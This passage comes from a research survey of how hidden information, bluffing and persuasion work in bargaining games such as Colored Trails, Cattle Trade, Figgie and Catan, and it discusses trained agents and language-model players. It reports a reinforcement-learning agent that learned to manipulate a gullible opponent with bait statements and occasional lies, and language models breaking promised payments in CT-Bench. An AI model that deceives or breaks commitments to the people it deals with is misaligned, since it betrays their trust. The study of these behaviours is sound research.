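3. The computer picks one player at random to propose an exchange. If the other accepts, the chips change hands, the pieces move and the game ends.
4. If the other player refuses, it makes a counter-offer. If the first player refuses that, the game ends without a deal.

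The experiments used two boards. On the symmetric board, both of a player's possible goals were four squares away, and hiding the real one concealed which of two colours the player lacked. On the asymmetric board, the possible goals were three and five squares away, and hiding the real one concealed whether the player lacked one chip or two.

The last offer is take-it-or-leave-it, so in theory the player who makes it can take almost everything. On the symmetric board, that player gains 215 points and leaves the other 25. The first proposer foresees this and offers the same split immediately, trading 21 chips for two. In a longer version of the paper, Peled, Gal and Kraus (2014) show that each board has an equilibrium in which both players hide their goals, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. The asymmetric board also has an equilibrium in which both reveal their goals.

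Hiding a goal gains a player very little in this analysis. If the last proposer does not know which colour the other player lacks, it includes a chip of each colour in its offer, so the other player gains 25 points instead of 20. On the asymmetric board, hiding is also worth 5 points. The order of play matters far more, since the last proposer gains 190 points more than the other player.

In the equilibrium where both players reveal their goals, each assumes that a silent player needs only one chip. A player who needs two must therefore reveal its goal or receive too few chips to reach it, which is a form of unravelling. The needier player here has more reason to speak, whereas Ana had the most reason to stay silent when she needed a card badly.

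People behaved roughly this way, though most hid their goals. In the 2011 data, players on the asymmetric board revealed their goals 46% of the time when they lacked two chips and 37% when they lacked one. On the symmetric board, players revealed them 41% of the time. Peled and colleagues suggest that players who lacked two chips wanted to justify asking for both. Many of those who hid their goals also bluffed by asking for more chips than they needed. On the asymmetric board, players who lacked one chip did this in 65% of games, and players who lacked two did it in 56%.

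### SIGAL against the equilibrium agent

The researchers tested two programs against people. One followed the equilibrium strategies. The other, the Sigmoid Acceptance Learning Agent (SIGAL), learned from earlier games which offers people accept. It estimated the probability of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $u$ is a weighted sum of several features of the offer. The most important were how much the person would gain, which made acceptance more likely, and how much more SIGAL would gain than the person, which made it less likely. The others were whether each player had revealed its goal and, in the second round, what the rejected first offer would have given each of them.

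SIGAL learned the weights from 44 games between people and 170 games between people and a program that made random offers. The random offers showed how people respond to offers that no person would make. SIGAL assumed that a person who refused an offer would make an equally generous one in return. It chose the offer with the best average result, taking into account the chance of refusal and, in the first round, the counter-offer it expected.

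The 2011 experiment used 228 students. 2% of SIGAL's games with people ended without a deal, compared with 27% of games between people. SIGAL gained 111 points on average as first proposer and 121 as second proposer, while people in those roles gained 87 and 77 against each other. The 2014 version brought the total to 260 students and 143 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In that version, people also did better with SIGAL, gaining 112 points against it and 91 against each other.

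In 2011, SIGAL's first-round offers asked for about as much as people's did but gave the other player more. SIGAL's offers gave 121 points to itself and 120 to the other player, while people's gave 123 to themselves and 96 to the other player. SIGAL's offers therefore added up to almost exactly the 240-point surplus of the worked example, while people's fell about 20 points short in the first round and about 50 points short in the second. Much of the shortfall probably came from people proposing exchanges that left the other player unable to reach its goal, which SIGAL never did.

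A proposer could avoid that mistake without knowing the other player's goal. The researchers had chosen boards on which at least one exchange let both players reach any of their possible goals, and covering both possible goals could take as little as one extra chip. This probably helps explain why SIGAL's own decision to reveal its goal made no clear difference. A version that always revealed its goal gained 114 points on average, and one that never did gained 118. In a game with scarcer chips or more possible goals, hiding a goal could hurt a player much more.

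The equilibrium agent did worse than SIGAL and, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016), worse than people. In the last round it offered people an average of 25 points and kept 215, and they refused 54% of these offers. In the first round it offered people 219 points and kept 20, and they accepted 82% of the time.

The refusals are the more striking failure, but the generous first offers hurt the equilibrium agent's score more. The selfish offers were accepted 46% of the time and still earned about 99 points each, not far below the roughly 110 that SIGAL's last-round offers earned. The generous first offers earned about 16. The agent made them because its strategy assumed that the other player would refuse anything less and then take nearly everything in the last round. People were less ruthless than that, and their last-round offers left the other player an average of 66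 points in the 2011 data and 81 in the 2014 data.

The equilibrium agent might have done better against opponents who cared more about their scores. Participants received a fixed reward, such as course credit, so they lost nothing by refusing an insulting offer. The type of participant also mattered, with Mechanical Turk workers accepting 75% of first-round offers and students accepting 59%. The comparison with human play is also less certain than the averages suggest. In 2011 it rested on only 22 games, in which people accepted 14% of each other's second-round offers, compared with 63% in 2014.

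People who revealed their goals to SIGAL got worse offers. On the asymmetric board, the version of SIGAL that hid its own goal made offers that would give it 125 points if the person had revealed theirs and 115 if not. It had learned that people who revealed their goals were more willing to accept offers that favoured it. But people chose whether to reveal, so those who did may already have been more agreeable. The comparison between the two versions of SIGAL does not have this problem, because the researchers fixed what each version revealed.

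### If players could lie

These experiments tested only whether people would reveal the truth, because the software blocked false claims. Whether players could trust an unproven claim would depend on what it was about.

On the symmetric board, a player who lied about its missing colour would risk getting a chip it could not use, so it has a reason to tell the truth and the other player has a reason to believe it. On the asymmetric board, a player who lacks one purple chip would gain by claiming to lack two. In the equilibrium where both players reveal, the last proposer leaves a player who lacks two chips just enough to reach its goal. A player who lacks only one could take the same deal, travel three squares instead of five and keep two chips, so it would gain 20 points instead of 10. If all players claimed to lack two chips, the other player would learn nothing from the claim. The bluffing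 in people's offers suggests that many of them would lie in this way.

Because players decided simultaneously, neither could make revealing its goal conditional on the other doing the same. In the 2009 experiment, players revealed their goals one at a time, but the player who asked did not have to give anything in return. Both players revealed their goals in only 10 of the 112 games.

### Hidden chips and language models

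A 2013 follow-up by Peled, Gal and Kraus, *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, hid players' chips instead of their goals. In each of up to five rounds, each player chose which of its chips to show and could offer only chips it had already shown.

The researchers built a new agent, MERN, which revealed its chips gradually. In a study with 410 people, Peled and colleagues found that 78% of MERN's proposals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 17% of people's. A proposal is Pareto-optimal if no other exchange would make one player better off without making the other worse off. People accepted 19% of MERN's proposals and 36% of each other's, but MERN often held out until the other player gave in. These figures reflect both MERN's bargaining and its gradual disclosure, so they do not isolate the effect of the disclosure.

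Later researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two such agents make competing offers to a third without seeing each other's chips. The third agent sees everyone's chips, and no agent can reveal its own to the others.

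A limited search found no Colored Trails experiment in which language models choose whether to reveal a hidden goal. The closest is CT-Bench, a two-player game introduced by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026). *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* reports their tests of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing a copy of itself, and leaves incomplete information to future work. In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's moves and can later break the promise. On average, the models failed to make 32% of the promised payments, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

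On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Without enforceable contracts, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than if they had not interacted. When players could agree in advance on enforceable payments for particular squares, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models settled for balanced agreements because they failed to spot the ones that would have rewarded the stronger player. Models may therefore miss good deals even when they know each other's goals, although most played each board only once under each set of rules. An experiment on hidden goals would need a version with open goals for comparison, to show how many deals were missed because the goals were hidden.

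## Card games with face-down offers and hidden hands: Cattle Trade and Figgie

In the main Colored Trails experiments, players could see each other's chips but not each other's goals. In Cattle Trade, by contrast, everyone can see which cards a player needs, but not how much money it has to buy them. In Figgie, players hide their cards, and at first nobody knows which cards are worth anything.

### The rules of Cattle Trade

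Müller and Müller based Cattle Trade on *Kuhhandel*, a German card game whose name means "cow trade" and also "horse-trading" in the sense of shady bargaining. In their experiments, four players compete for 40 animal cards, four each of ten animals. A complete set of four scores between 10 points (chickens) and 1,000 (horses), and an incomplete set scores nothing. The final score is

$$\text{score} = n \times \sum_{q} v_q$$

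where $n$ is the number of sets a player has completed and $v_q$ is the value of each.

In an example from the rules published by Ravensburger, the maker of the original game, three players have completed all ten sets between them. Andi has three sets worth 1,390 in total and scores 4,170. Ben has two worth 1,300 and scores 2,600. Claudia's are worth only 1,160, but she has five of them, so she wins with 5,800.

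Because of the multiplication, the same set is worth different amounts to different players. The chicken set gives 10 points to a player with no other sets, but it would raise Ben's score from 2,600 to 3,930. These values are public, though, because the animals lie face up and anyone can calculate the scores.

The combined score is a poor measure of how well the players cooperated. It is 12,570 in Ravensburger's example, but would be 38,500 if one player owned every animal. The others would not want that outcome, because only the player with the highest score wins.

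Each player starts with 90 coins in seven cards: one 50, four 10s and two worth zero. Players can see how many money cards the others have, but not the cards' values. Nobody gives change, so a player who owes 60 and has only a 100 pays 100. Each time a donkey turns up, every player receives more money, from 50 coins for the first donkey up to 500 for the fourth. Money left over at the end scores nothing.

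On its turn, a player either auctions the top card of the deck or challenges another player to a trade. In an auction, the other players bid, and the auctioneer either sells the card to the highest bidder or keeps it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. If Ana auctions a horse and Ben's bid of 100 is the highest, he gets either the horse or 100 coins from Ana. Bidding low to hide his interest is risky for Ben, because Ana can then keep the horse cheaply. A player who wins with a bid it cannot pay must show everyone its money, and the auction starts again.

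### A trade challenge, step by step

Suppose Ana and Ben each have one cow and it is Ana's turn.

1. Ana challenges Ben for his cow. She can only name an animal that they both have, and he cannot decline the challenge.
2. She puts some money cards face down. Ben sees how many there are but not what they are worth.
3. Ben can accept, in which case he takes the money without looking at it first and gives Ana his cow. Or he can make a counter-offer by putting down money cards of his own.
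4. If he makes a counter-offer, they swap piles and count them in secret. Whoever offered more gets the other's cow, and each keeps the money it received.
5. If the offers are equal, both players make new ones, and Ana wins after a third tie. Under Ravensburger's rules, she wins on the first.

If each player has two cows, the loser gives both to the winner. The other players learn who won but not how much either player offered.

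Suppose Ana puts down her two zeros and Ben answers with a 50. Ben gets Ana's cow and the two zeros, which he can use for his own bluff, and Ana gets his 50 coins. If Ana puts down 60 instead, she wins Ben's cow and gets his 50, so the cow costs her only 10. If Ben had accepted her offer, it would have cost her 60.

Every challenge in Cattle Trade ends with one player handing over a card, so hiding too much cannot leave players without a deal, as it can in most bargaining games. But the card can go to the player who values it less. If a cow is worth 300 coins to Ana and 100 to Ben, a failed bluff that moves her cow to him leaves them 200 coins worse off in total.

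### When a zero offer pays

Now suppose a cow is worth $v$ coins to each of them. Ben accepts with probability $a$ and otherwise makes a counter-offer of $x$. If Ana offers nothing, she expects to gain

$$a v + (1-a)(x - v)$$

With $v = 200$ and $x = 50$, she breaks even when $a = 150/350$, or about 0.43. In general, the break-even point is $(v-x)/(2v-x)$, which is always below one half because a bluffer who gets caught still keeps the counter-offer.

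The language models that Müller and Müller tested had acceptance rates on both sides of the 43% break-even rate. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, accepted 36.3% of the offers it received. If Ben accepted at that rate, Ana's bluff would lose her 23 coins on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest, accepted 51.1%, which would earn her 29. But these rates are averages over offers for all kinds of animals, and the models accepted more often when more cards were at stake, so neither rate is the chance that a particular bluff for a 200-coin cow would work.

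Breaking even is also too low a bar if Ana has money. Suppose she makes a real offer $y$ that is large enough to beat Ben's counter-offer. She then expects to gain

$$v - y + (1-a)x$$

If she uses the same number of cards, Ben cannot tell the two offers apart, so $a$ and $x$ are the same in both formulas. Bluffing is then better only if $a > 1 - y/(2v)$. If 60 coins were enough to win, Ben would have to accept more than 85% of the time for bluffing to be better. Even if she had to offer the full 200, he would have to accept more than half the time, and only one of the ten players in the study accepted that often.

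So bluffing mainly suits a player who cannot afford to beat the likely counter-offer. If Ana will lose anyway, she should offer nothing, since any coins she puts down go to Ben.

Ben's calculation is more lopsided. He receives Ana's money whether he accepts or makes a counter-offer, so countering with a single 10 costs him only 10 coins more than accepting. If her pile is worthless, he keeps his cow and wins hers, which leaves him $2v$ better off in cattle than accepting would. Ignoring ties, a 10-coin counter-offer beats accepting whenever the chance of a bluff is above $10/(2v)$, which is 2.5% for a 200-coin cow.

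Players in the study made pure zero offers between 7% and 31% of the time. Even if only 7% of offers are pure zeros, a 10-coin counter-offer is worth making for any card worth more than about 71 coins, so most of the language models were probably accepting far too often. Giving up a card for an unseen pile makes less sense the more the card is worth, yet the models accepted more often in bigger trades, which Müller and Müller read as a sign that the models adjusted to the stakes.

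### Which players won

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven language models, all chosen for their low cost. All four players were language models in 70 of the games, and one language model played against three code agents in the other 172.

One of the code agents, TrackerAgent, counts the other players' cards and estimates their money. It bids just above what it estimates a rival can afford, and bases its offers in trade challenges on the other player's estimated cash. SetRaceAgent tries to complete sets regardless of cost. EconomyAgent limits its spending each turn and bluffs only when it estimates that a counter-offer is unlikely.

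The ratings and behaviour figures below cover 98 games: the 70 between language models and 28 in which a language model faced one code agent of each kind. The ratings come from TrueSkill, a skill-rating system. The wins column covers the mixed games, in which an average player would win 25%.

| Player | Rating | Wins against code agents | Offers worth zero | Offers accepted | Points per coin spent | Auctions with an overbid |
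|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 67.9% | 8.8% | 36.3% | 1.77 | 0.00% |
| TrackerAgent (code) | 28.7 | – | 27.0% | 0.0% | 1.55 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 50.0% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 1.46 | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent (code) | 27.3 | – | 23.0% | 34.8% | 1.46 | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 1 of 4 games | 15.7% | 44.3% | 0.80 | 0.43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 10.7% | 17.0% | 45.1% | 0.70 | 0.49% |
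| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 28.6% | 0.74 | 0.47% |
| EconomyAgent (code) | 22.1 | – | 30.6% | 14.8% | 0.78 | 0.00% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 7.1% | 15.6% | 26.4% | 0.69 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.0% | 25.7% | 51.1% | 0.23 | 1.20% |

In the 98 rated games, Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of the time, TrackerAgent 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 44.9%.

### How a program counts hidden money

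TrackerAgent was rated above six of the seven language models. It can estimate how much money rivals hold because much of that money changes hands in public. All players start with 90 coins and receive the same donkey payments, and everyone hears the auction prices. A player who has received 50 coins from the first donkey, paid 60 for a sheep and earned 30 by selling a goose should have 110 left. This count misses only the sums in face-down trades and anything the player overpaid for lack of change. A rival who has kept count knows a bid of 120 will probably beat that player.

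A player who keeps count also knows when it is safe to offer zero coins. If Ben has no money, he can at most tie Ana's offer of zero, so she takes his card for nothing. Gemini 3 Flash offered 0 coins to bankrupt players and more than 500 to rich ones contesting valuable animals.

TrackerAgent's refusal to accept any offer probably helped too, because no opponent could bluff it into giving up a card while it had a coin to spend, so its results don't show how much the counting alone helped. Müller and Müller argue from TrackerAgent's lead over SetRaceAgent in the ratings that using information matters more than chasing sets, but that lead is only 1.4 points, and the margins of error are more than three points each way. TrackerAgent's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is even smaller. Each code agent played only 28 of the rated games, always against the other two and one language model.

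The language models retained less of the game's history than TrackerAgent did. Müller and Müller point out that both received the same observable information. But a game lasts 50 to 60 turns, and at each decision a model had access to only about ten recent events and its own notes, which were limited to roughly 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words. A model could have kept up by recording every player's balance in its notes, but it would have had to come up with this method and get the arithmetic right, while TrackerAgent had the method and the arithmetic built into its code.

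### Why frequent bluffing was not a sign of strength

Among the language models, the two best performers bluffed least and the worst bluffed most. In an earlier workshop version of the study, with six models and 33 games, Müller and Müller also found that pure bluffing did badly, while higher offers and more frequent use of the right to buy were associated with success. The three code agents don't fit this pattern. Each bluffed in at least 23% of its offers, yet they finished second, fourth and eighth.

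Part of the reason is that the bluff rate counts every offer made up only of zeros, whatever the player's motive. A zero offer is a safe way to take a card from a player with no money, but when made to a rich player it might be a calculated risk, or the challenger might have run out of money. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly challenged other players after spending all its money. In one game it tried to win a goose with no money cards, an offer that anyone with a spare 10 could beat.

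Whether a bluff gains or loses coins depends on how often the opponent accepts. With the 200-coin cow and a 50-coin counter-offer, a bluff costs Ana 150 coins against a player who never accepts and earns her 29 on average against one who accepts 51.1% of the time. A player who bluffs everyone at the same rate misses some of the gains against the second kind of opponent and takes some avoidable losses against the first.

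The stronger players also scored more points per coin spent. Müller and Müller treat this as evidence that disciplined spending goes with success, but the measure is final score divided by spending, so a high score in itself raises it. The cost of completing a set is better evidence. The best players paid 600 to 750 coins per set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite paid 1,193.

Most of the models sometimes bid more money than they had, which the code agents never did. But even Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did this in only 1.2% of auctions. A game has at most 40 auctions, so that is less than once every two games, too rarely to explain more than a small part of the model's last-place finish.

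Some models also kept raising their own bids when nobody else was bidding. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds. It seems not to have noticed that it had no competition, though Müller and Müller caution that a player might do this deliberately for a card it badly wants. TrackerAgent made 58.7% of its bids when it was already the highest bidder and still came second.

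All of these results come from inexpensive models that Müller and Müller ran at low reasoning effort, so they are weak evidence of what larger models could do with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 14 games, and no humans took part. Luck also has a large effect on the results. Gemini 3 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 4,026 points around a mean of 6,232. Because players cannot talk, Ana cannot falsely tell Ben that her pile holds 200 coins, a kind of lie that Settlers of Catan and Sheriff of Nottingham allow.

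### Figgie: trading before anyone knows what is valuable

Figgie is a fast trading game that the trading firm Jane Street invented in 2013. A former employee writes in *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics* that the firm created it to train interns.

Jane Street's *How to Play* gives the rules of Figgie. Four or five players put a total of $200 into a pot and receive equal shares of a 40-card deck. One suit has twelve cards, two have ten and one has eight, but the players don't know which is which. The *goal suit* is the other suit of the same colour as the twelve-card suit. If there are twelve spades, clubs are the goal suit.

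For four minutes, any player can offer to buy or sell a card at any time. After each trade, all standing offers expire. At the end, each card of the goal suit earns its owner $10 from the pot. The rest of the pot, $100 or $120 depending on the size of the goal suit, goes to whoever has the most cards of that suit. All other cards are worthless.

A player's own hand is its first clue. Suppose Ana is one of four players and receives five spades, two clubs, two hearts and a diamond. There are twelve possible decks, all equally likely. The likelihood of her hand under each is proportional to

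$$\prod_s \binom{d_s}{c_s}$$

where $d_s$ is the number of cards of suit $s$ in that deck and $c_s$ is the number she has. Adding up the decks for each goal suit gives a 49% chance that it is clubs, 19% each for spades and diamonds, and 14% for hearts. Her five spades have almost doubled the chance of clubs from the original 25%.

Ana now wants more clubs, but if she bids eagerly for them, the others may guess why and raise their prices or start buying clubs themselves. A card in Figgie has much the same basic value to everyone, so Ana mostly has to hide her evidence about that value.

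Jane Street describes the main skill as finding trades that benefit both buyer and seller, but the pot is fixed, so trades cannot increase the players' total winnings. Suppose clubs are the goal suit, with ten cards, and Ana and Chloe have four each while Ben and a fourth player, Dan, have one each. Ana and Chloe would split the $100 bonus. If Ana buys Ben's club, she gains $10 for the card and another $50 of the bonus, while Ben gives up only $10. That leaves Ana and Ben a gain of $50 to share, all of it from Chloe's half of the bonus. Two players can also trade because they disagree about which suit is the goal, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

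### What a trade reveals

Ozerov, DiSilvio and Luo (2021), in *Traders in a Strange Land*, simulated Figgie with several kinds of code agent. The most successful was a card counter called the fundamentalist. It starts from its own hand, as Ana does, and then watches the trades. Every sale is a small verifiable disclosure, because when a player sells a heart, everyone can see that it had one. If the card counter hasn't already accounted for that heart, it adds the card to its total and updates the probabilities of the twelve decks.

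The second kind of agent, the bottom-feeder, estimates what a card is worth from another player's prices instead of counting cards. It averages that player's last four offers to buy a suit, averages the last four offers to sell it, and takes the midpoint. This works because the card counter picks its prices at random from equal ranges below and above what it thinks the card is worth. If it values a heart at $12, it offers to buy at between $0 and $12 and to sell at between $12 and $24. One offer reveals little, but the averages tend towards $6 and $18, and their midpoint is $12.

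Ozerov and colleagues ran 100 games for each mix of players. In every mix, the card counter earned the most on average. Across the cases they showed, it finished with about $408 in cash and $75 from the pot, compared with $350 and $50 for an average player. The bottom-feeders that copied it did better than agents trading at random but worse than the card counter, because they always lagged behind it. In one round, the card counter bought three cards of the same suit for more than $10 each, which makes sense only for a player hoping to win the bonus. The bottom-feeder's estimate for that suit then rose to about $10.

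According to Ozerov and colleagues, the copying limited the card counters' success. But in this simulation, a card counter still earned more alongside bottom-feeders, to which it leaked its estimate, than alongside a second card counter, which could work out the estimate itself.

When all four players were bottom-feeders, nobody traded, because each was waiting to learn from someone else's offers. The group loses nothing by not trading when the pot is fixed, but it would lose the entire surplus in a game where trades create one.

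### Paying to conceal a hand

None of the agents in these simulations tried to hide what it knew. A player who does may have to pay for it.

The simplest way to hide information is to hold back a sale. Ana thinks her spades are probably worthless, so she would like to sell them. But each sale gives card counters evidence that spades are plentiful, which suggests that clubs are the goal suit. If she can get $3 for a spade now and only $1 later, holding back two costs her $4. That is worthwhile if she can then buy clubs for at least $4 less in total.

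She could also buy a decoy. Suppose she wants three clubs, which would cost $6 each if the other players don't guess why she wants them and $10 each if they do. Secrecy would save her $12. If she overpays by $5 for a heart to mislead them, the decoy has to work at least 42% of the time to pay for itself.

*Reinforcement Learning for Figgie* (Yang, 2026) describes a solo student project at Stanford, so its results need more caution than those of a reviewed study. Yang first trained an agent to imitate a version of Ozerov and colleagues' card counter, then let it improve through practice. After that, the agent was profitable on average against every group of opponents Yang tried. It made $2 a game at a table with the card counter and two simpler programs. Yang suggests that the agent may have learned to make trades with a negative expected value in order to hide information or stop others from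 collecting a suit.

He calls this a hypothesis, and his own figures give it little support. The $2 profit has a standard error of about $1.60, so it could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the agent also made $2 at the same table, without ever buying a card at another player's asking price. The final version bought at the asking price 6.5 times a game and earned no more, though it finished first more often. At another table, where a random player replaced one of the simpler programs, such purchases rose from none to 3.2 a game and the agent's profit fell from $43 to $27. Yang had also added a reward for buying cards at a good price, which may be why the agent bought so many.

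The agent also had little to gain by hiding. The two simpler programs estimate card values from their own starting hands and ignore what other players do. The card counter tracks completed trades but not bids. When Yang's agent buys a card, the card counter gets information about the seller's hand, not the buyer's. At most, the agent could distort the count by bringing more cards of one suit into view. Blocking a rival's suit is a more plausible reason for a losing purchase against these opponents, but Yang did not test that either.

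Human players may be just as hard to mislead, but because they lack skill. A reader of *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics* commented that Figgie players' actions reveal little until the players are quite skilled, which takes more than a couple of hours of play.

No published Figgie experiment appears to have measured whether concealment increases a player's winnings. The bottom-feeder would be easier to mislead than any of Yang's opponents because it takes every bid at face value. If it were copying only Ana, she could raise its estimate of a heart by $1 with a single bid that was $8 too high. The bid would cost her nothing unless somebody sold her the heart.

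## Lying about hidden goods: Settlers of Catan and Sheriff of Nottingham

Players in Cattle Trade and Figgie can mislead each other only through the money or prices they offer. In the 1995 board game Settlers of Catan, players also talk, so they can lie about which cards they hold and need.

### What players can work out in Catan

In Settlers of Catan, two to four players collect cards for five resources (ore, wood, wheat, clay and sheep) and use them to build roads, settlements and cities. A road, for example, takes one clay and one wood. Building earns points, and the first player to reach 10 wins, so a player can lose by making a trade that helps a rival.

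In Settlers of Catan, players hide their cards, but they gain and lose most of them in public. Each turn starts with a dice roll that gives resources to the players who have built next to certain regions of the board. Everyone sees which cards each player receives, uses to build and swaps with other players. Players propose trades openly, and anyone who finds no partner can give the bank four cards of one kind for one of another.

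A roll of 7 interrupts this record about once every six turns. The player who rolled it steals a random card from someone, and players with large hands discard half their cards. The other players don't see which cards are stolen or discarded. Suppose Chloe knows that Ana has two wheat, a clay and a wood when Ben steals a card from her. As far as Chloe knows, there is a 50% chance that Ben took wheat, a 25% chance that he took clay and a 25% chance that he took wood. If Ana then builds a road, which uses a clay and a wood, Chloe knows that Ben took wheat.

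JSettlers, a code agent that many Catan studies use as a standard opponent, tracks hands perfectly until someone rolls a 7, then treats the affected player's whole hand as unknown. *Effects of Belief and Memory on Strategic Negotiation* (Guhe, Lascarides and colleagues, 2013) tested whether an agent does better when it knows more about other players' hands. In each experiment, one modified agent played 10,000 games against three standard ones, so an average player would win 25%. An agent that could see every hand won 24.4%, which is not significantly different from 25%. It made 7.5 offers a game, compared with its opponents' 13.6, and half of its offers succeeded, compared with 28% of theirs. An agent that had no information about other hands, and assumed opponents held the resources it asked for, won 24.1% but made 28.5 offers a game.

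Hidden cards led to many useless offers but didn't change who won. People might mind the useless offers more than programs do. All the agents used the same method to choose which trades to seek, so the experiment doesn't show what a player could gain by using knowledge of a rival's hand to bargain harder.

A player's plans are harder to track than its cards, but people reveal them when they talk. In a collection of human games that Guhe and colleagues examined, 34.8% of offers named only the resource the player wanted, as in "I need clay". In *Grounding Strategic Conversation*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues used such chat to estimate players' preferences and predict their trades.

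A player who knows that others are listening can use the same chat to mislead them. In one exchange from the human games, a player asked for rock. The other player had some, but replied only that he had lots of wheat, which was true. He kept his rock and eventually traded three wheat for a clay.

### An agent that learned to mislead

Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, tested whether an agent would discover such tricks by itself. They built a two-player game called Taikun with three resources: wheat, rock and sheep. The learning agent needs four wheat and five rocks, and its opponent, a code agent, needs four wheat and five sheep. The first player to collect everything it needs wins.

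Both players start with one unit of each resource. At the start of every round, each player randomly gains two units of one resource or loses one unit, and neither sees the other's change. The learning agent may then propose a one-for-one swap, which the opponent accepts or refuses, and the opponent may propose one in return.

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, usually over 1.5 million games. Its *state*, meaning what it could perceive, was how many of each resource it had, from 0 to 19, and whose turn it was, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 16,000 combinations. Its *actions* were the six possible swaps and doing nothing. In some experiments it could also say "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or "I really need sheep". Its *reward* was 1,000 for a win, 500 for a draw and −100 for a loss, with nothing extra for misleading anyone.

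Efstathiou and Lemon made one version of the opponent gullible. If the agent said that it really needed rock, this opponent became less likely to give it rock and more likely to give it wheat or sheep. This is reasonable in a race, where a player can gain by denying its rival resources. They checked this with opponents that always withheld one resource and otherwise traded at random. The agent won 53.4% of games against an opponent that withheld rock and 50.0% against one that withheld wheat, little more than the 49.5% it won against the original opponent.

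The last column of the table comes from dividing the agent's statements by the number of test games.

| Opponent | Agent wins | Opponent wins | Statements per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot make statements | 49.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Believes statements | 59.2% | 39.8% | 7.8 |
| Believes them, but stops trading if it detects manipulation | 53.2% | 45.2% | 7.7 |
| Believes them, but wins at once if it detects manipulation | 36.1% | 61.2% | 1.0 |

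The statements raised the agent's win rate by 9.7 percentage points. The 15.47% gain reported in the paper's abstract is the increase in the agent's lead over its opponent.

The agent hardly ever lied to the gullible opponent. In 20,000 test games, it truthfully said it needed rock 87,123 times and wheat 68,974 times, and falsely claimed to need sheep only 18 times. The opponent responded to the true statements by holding back rock and wheat and handing over sheep, which the opponent itself needed. The agent hoarded the sheep and traded some of them back for rock.

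In Colored Trails, players who revealed their goals usually got more help. In Taikun, stating a need gives a rival a reason to withhold that resource, so the agent used true statements as bait.

Efstathiou and Lemon then gave the opponent a chance of noticing that the agent was manipulating it. The chance began at 10% and rose with every statement the agent made, reaching 100% at the tenth. It did not depend on whether the statements were true, so the agent risked punishment even when it told the truth.

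When the opponent punished the agent by refusing to trade, the agent talked as much as before. Even if the chance of detection had stayed at 10% for each statement, an agent that made seven statements would have been caught more than half the time. The opponent must have cut off trade in many games, but the agent won more often than it did without statements. The punishment was probably weak because players in Taikun can reach their goals through chance alone, and because a player who refuses to trade also loses the benefit of trading.

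When detection meant losing the game, the agent switched to about one statement per game, almost always the lie that it needed sheep, which made the opponent readier to part with wheat and rock. It won only 36.1% of games, but could have won about 49.5% by never speaking. Efstathiou and Lemon attributed the low win rate to the shorter training of 350,000 games. They estimated that one lie at the start of each game could raise it to about 49%, which would still be no better than silence. To get that figure, they subtracted a 10% risk of detection from the 59% win rate in the experiment without punishment. But the agent made almost eight statements a game in that experiment, so one lie would probably achieve less.

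In this experiment, the opponent drew no conclusions from the swaps the agent proposed. Efstathiou and Lemon later used opponents that did, in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models* (2015). This is closer to Catan, where any request for clay suggests a need for it.

### Persuading rivals to trade

A player can also make claims about the other player's interests. In *Persuasion in Complex Games*, Guhe and Lascarides (2014) let a Catan agent add an argument to a trade offer, for example that the other player could build a settlement immediately with the wheat on offer. When it did, the most gullible opponents accepted any trade they had the cards for.

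Against three gullible opponents, an agent that argued for every trade won 38.3% of games and made 40.7 arguments per game. An agent that argued only for trades that would let it build immediately won 36.3% and made 15.4 arguments per game. When only one of the three opponents was gullible, the selective agent still won 31.5%.

More careful opponents accepted an argument only if the trade would let them build something new. The agent that argued for every trade gained nothing against them, but the selective agent still did better than average. Guhe and Lascarides then had the selective agent track its opponents' cards and argue only when it believed its claim was true. Its win rate did not fall, and it needed only about a quarter as many arguments.

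Bluffing added nothing here because Ben knows his own cards. If Ana tells him a wheat will let him build a settlement when he has no clay, he can see she is wrong. He finds it much harder to judge whether a settlement now is worth the help the trade gives Ana, and she can exploit this without saying anything false.

People can be persuaded this way too. Lascarides found that human players were more likely to accept a trade that departed from their stated strategy if the offer came with a description of what it could lead to.

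### From trained agents to language models

These agents come from earlier research in which each program learned one game. *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced small tables of states with a neural network with 160 inputs and 73 possible actions. According to *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network* (2020), two agents with learned trading strategies won 49% and 52% of their games against three JSettlers agents. The 2020 study's own agents refused every trade and still beat JSettlers. Win rate in Catan is therefore a poor measure of negotiating skill, because an agent can make up for bad trading by building well.

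Language models have since played Catan too. *Agents of Change* (2025) tests some agents that choose moves directly from a description of the board, and another design in which several language-model agents analyse past games and rewrite the player's code. The study is mainly about long-term planning. Players cannot make false claims about their hands because its simulator, Catanatron, handles trades as structured proposals.

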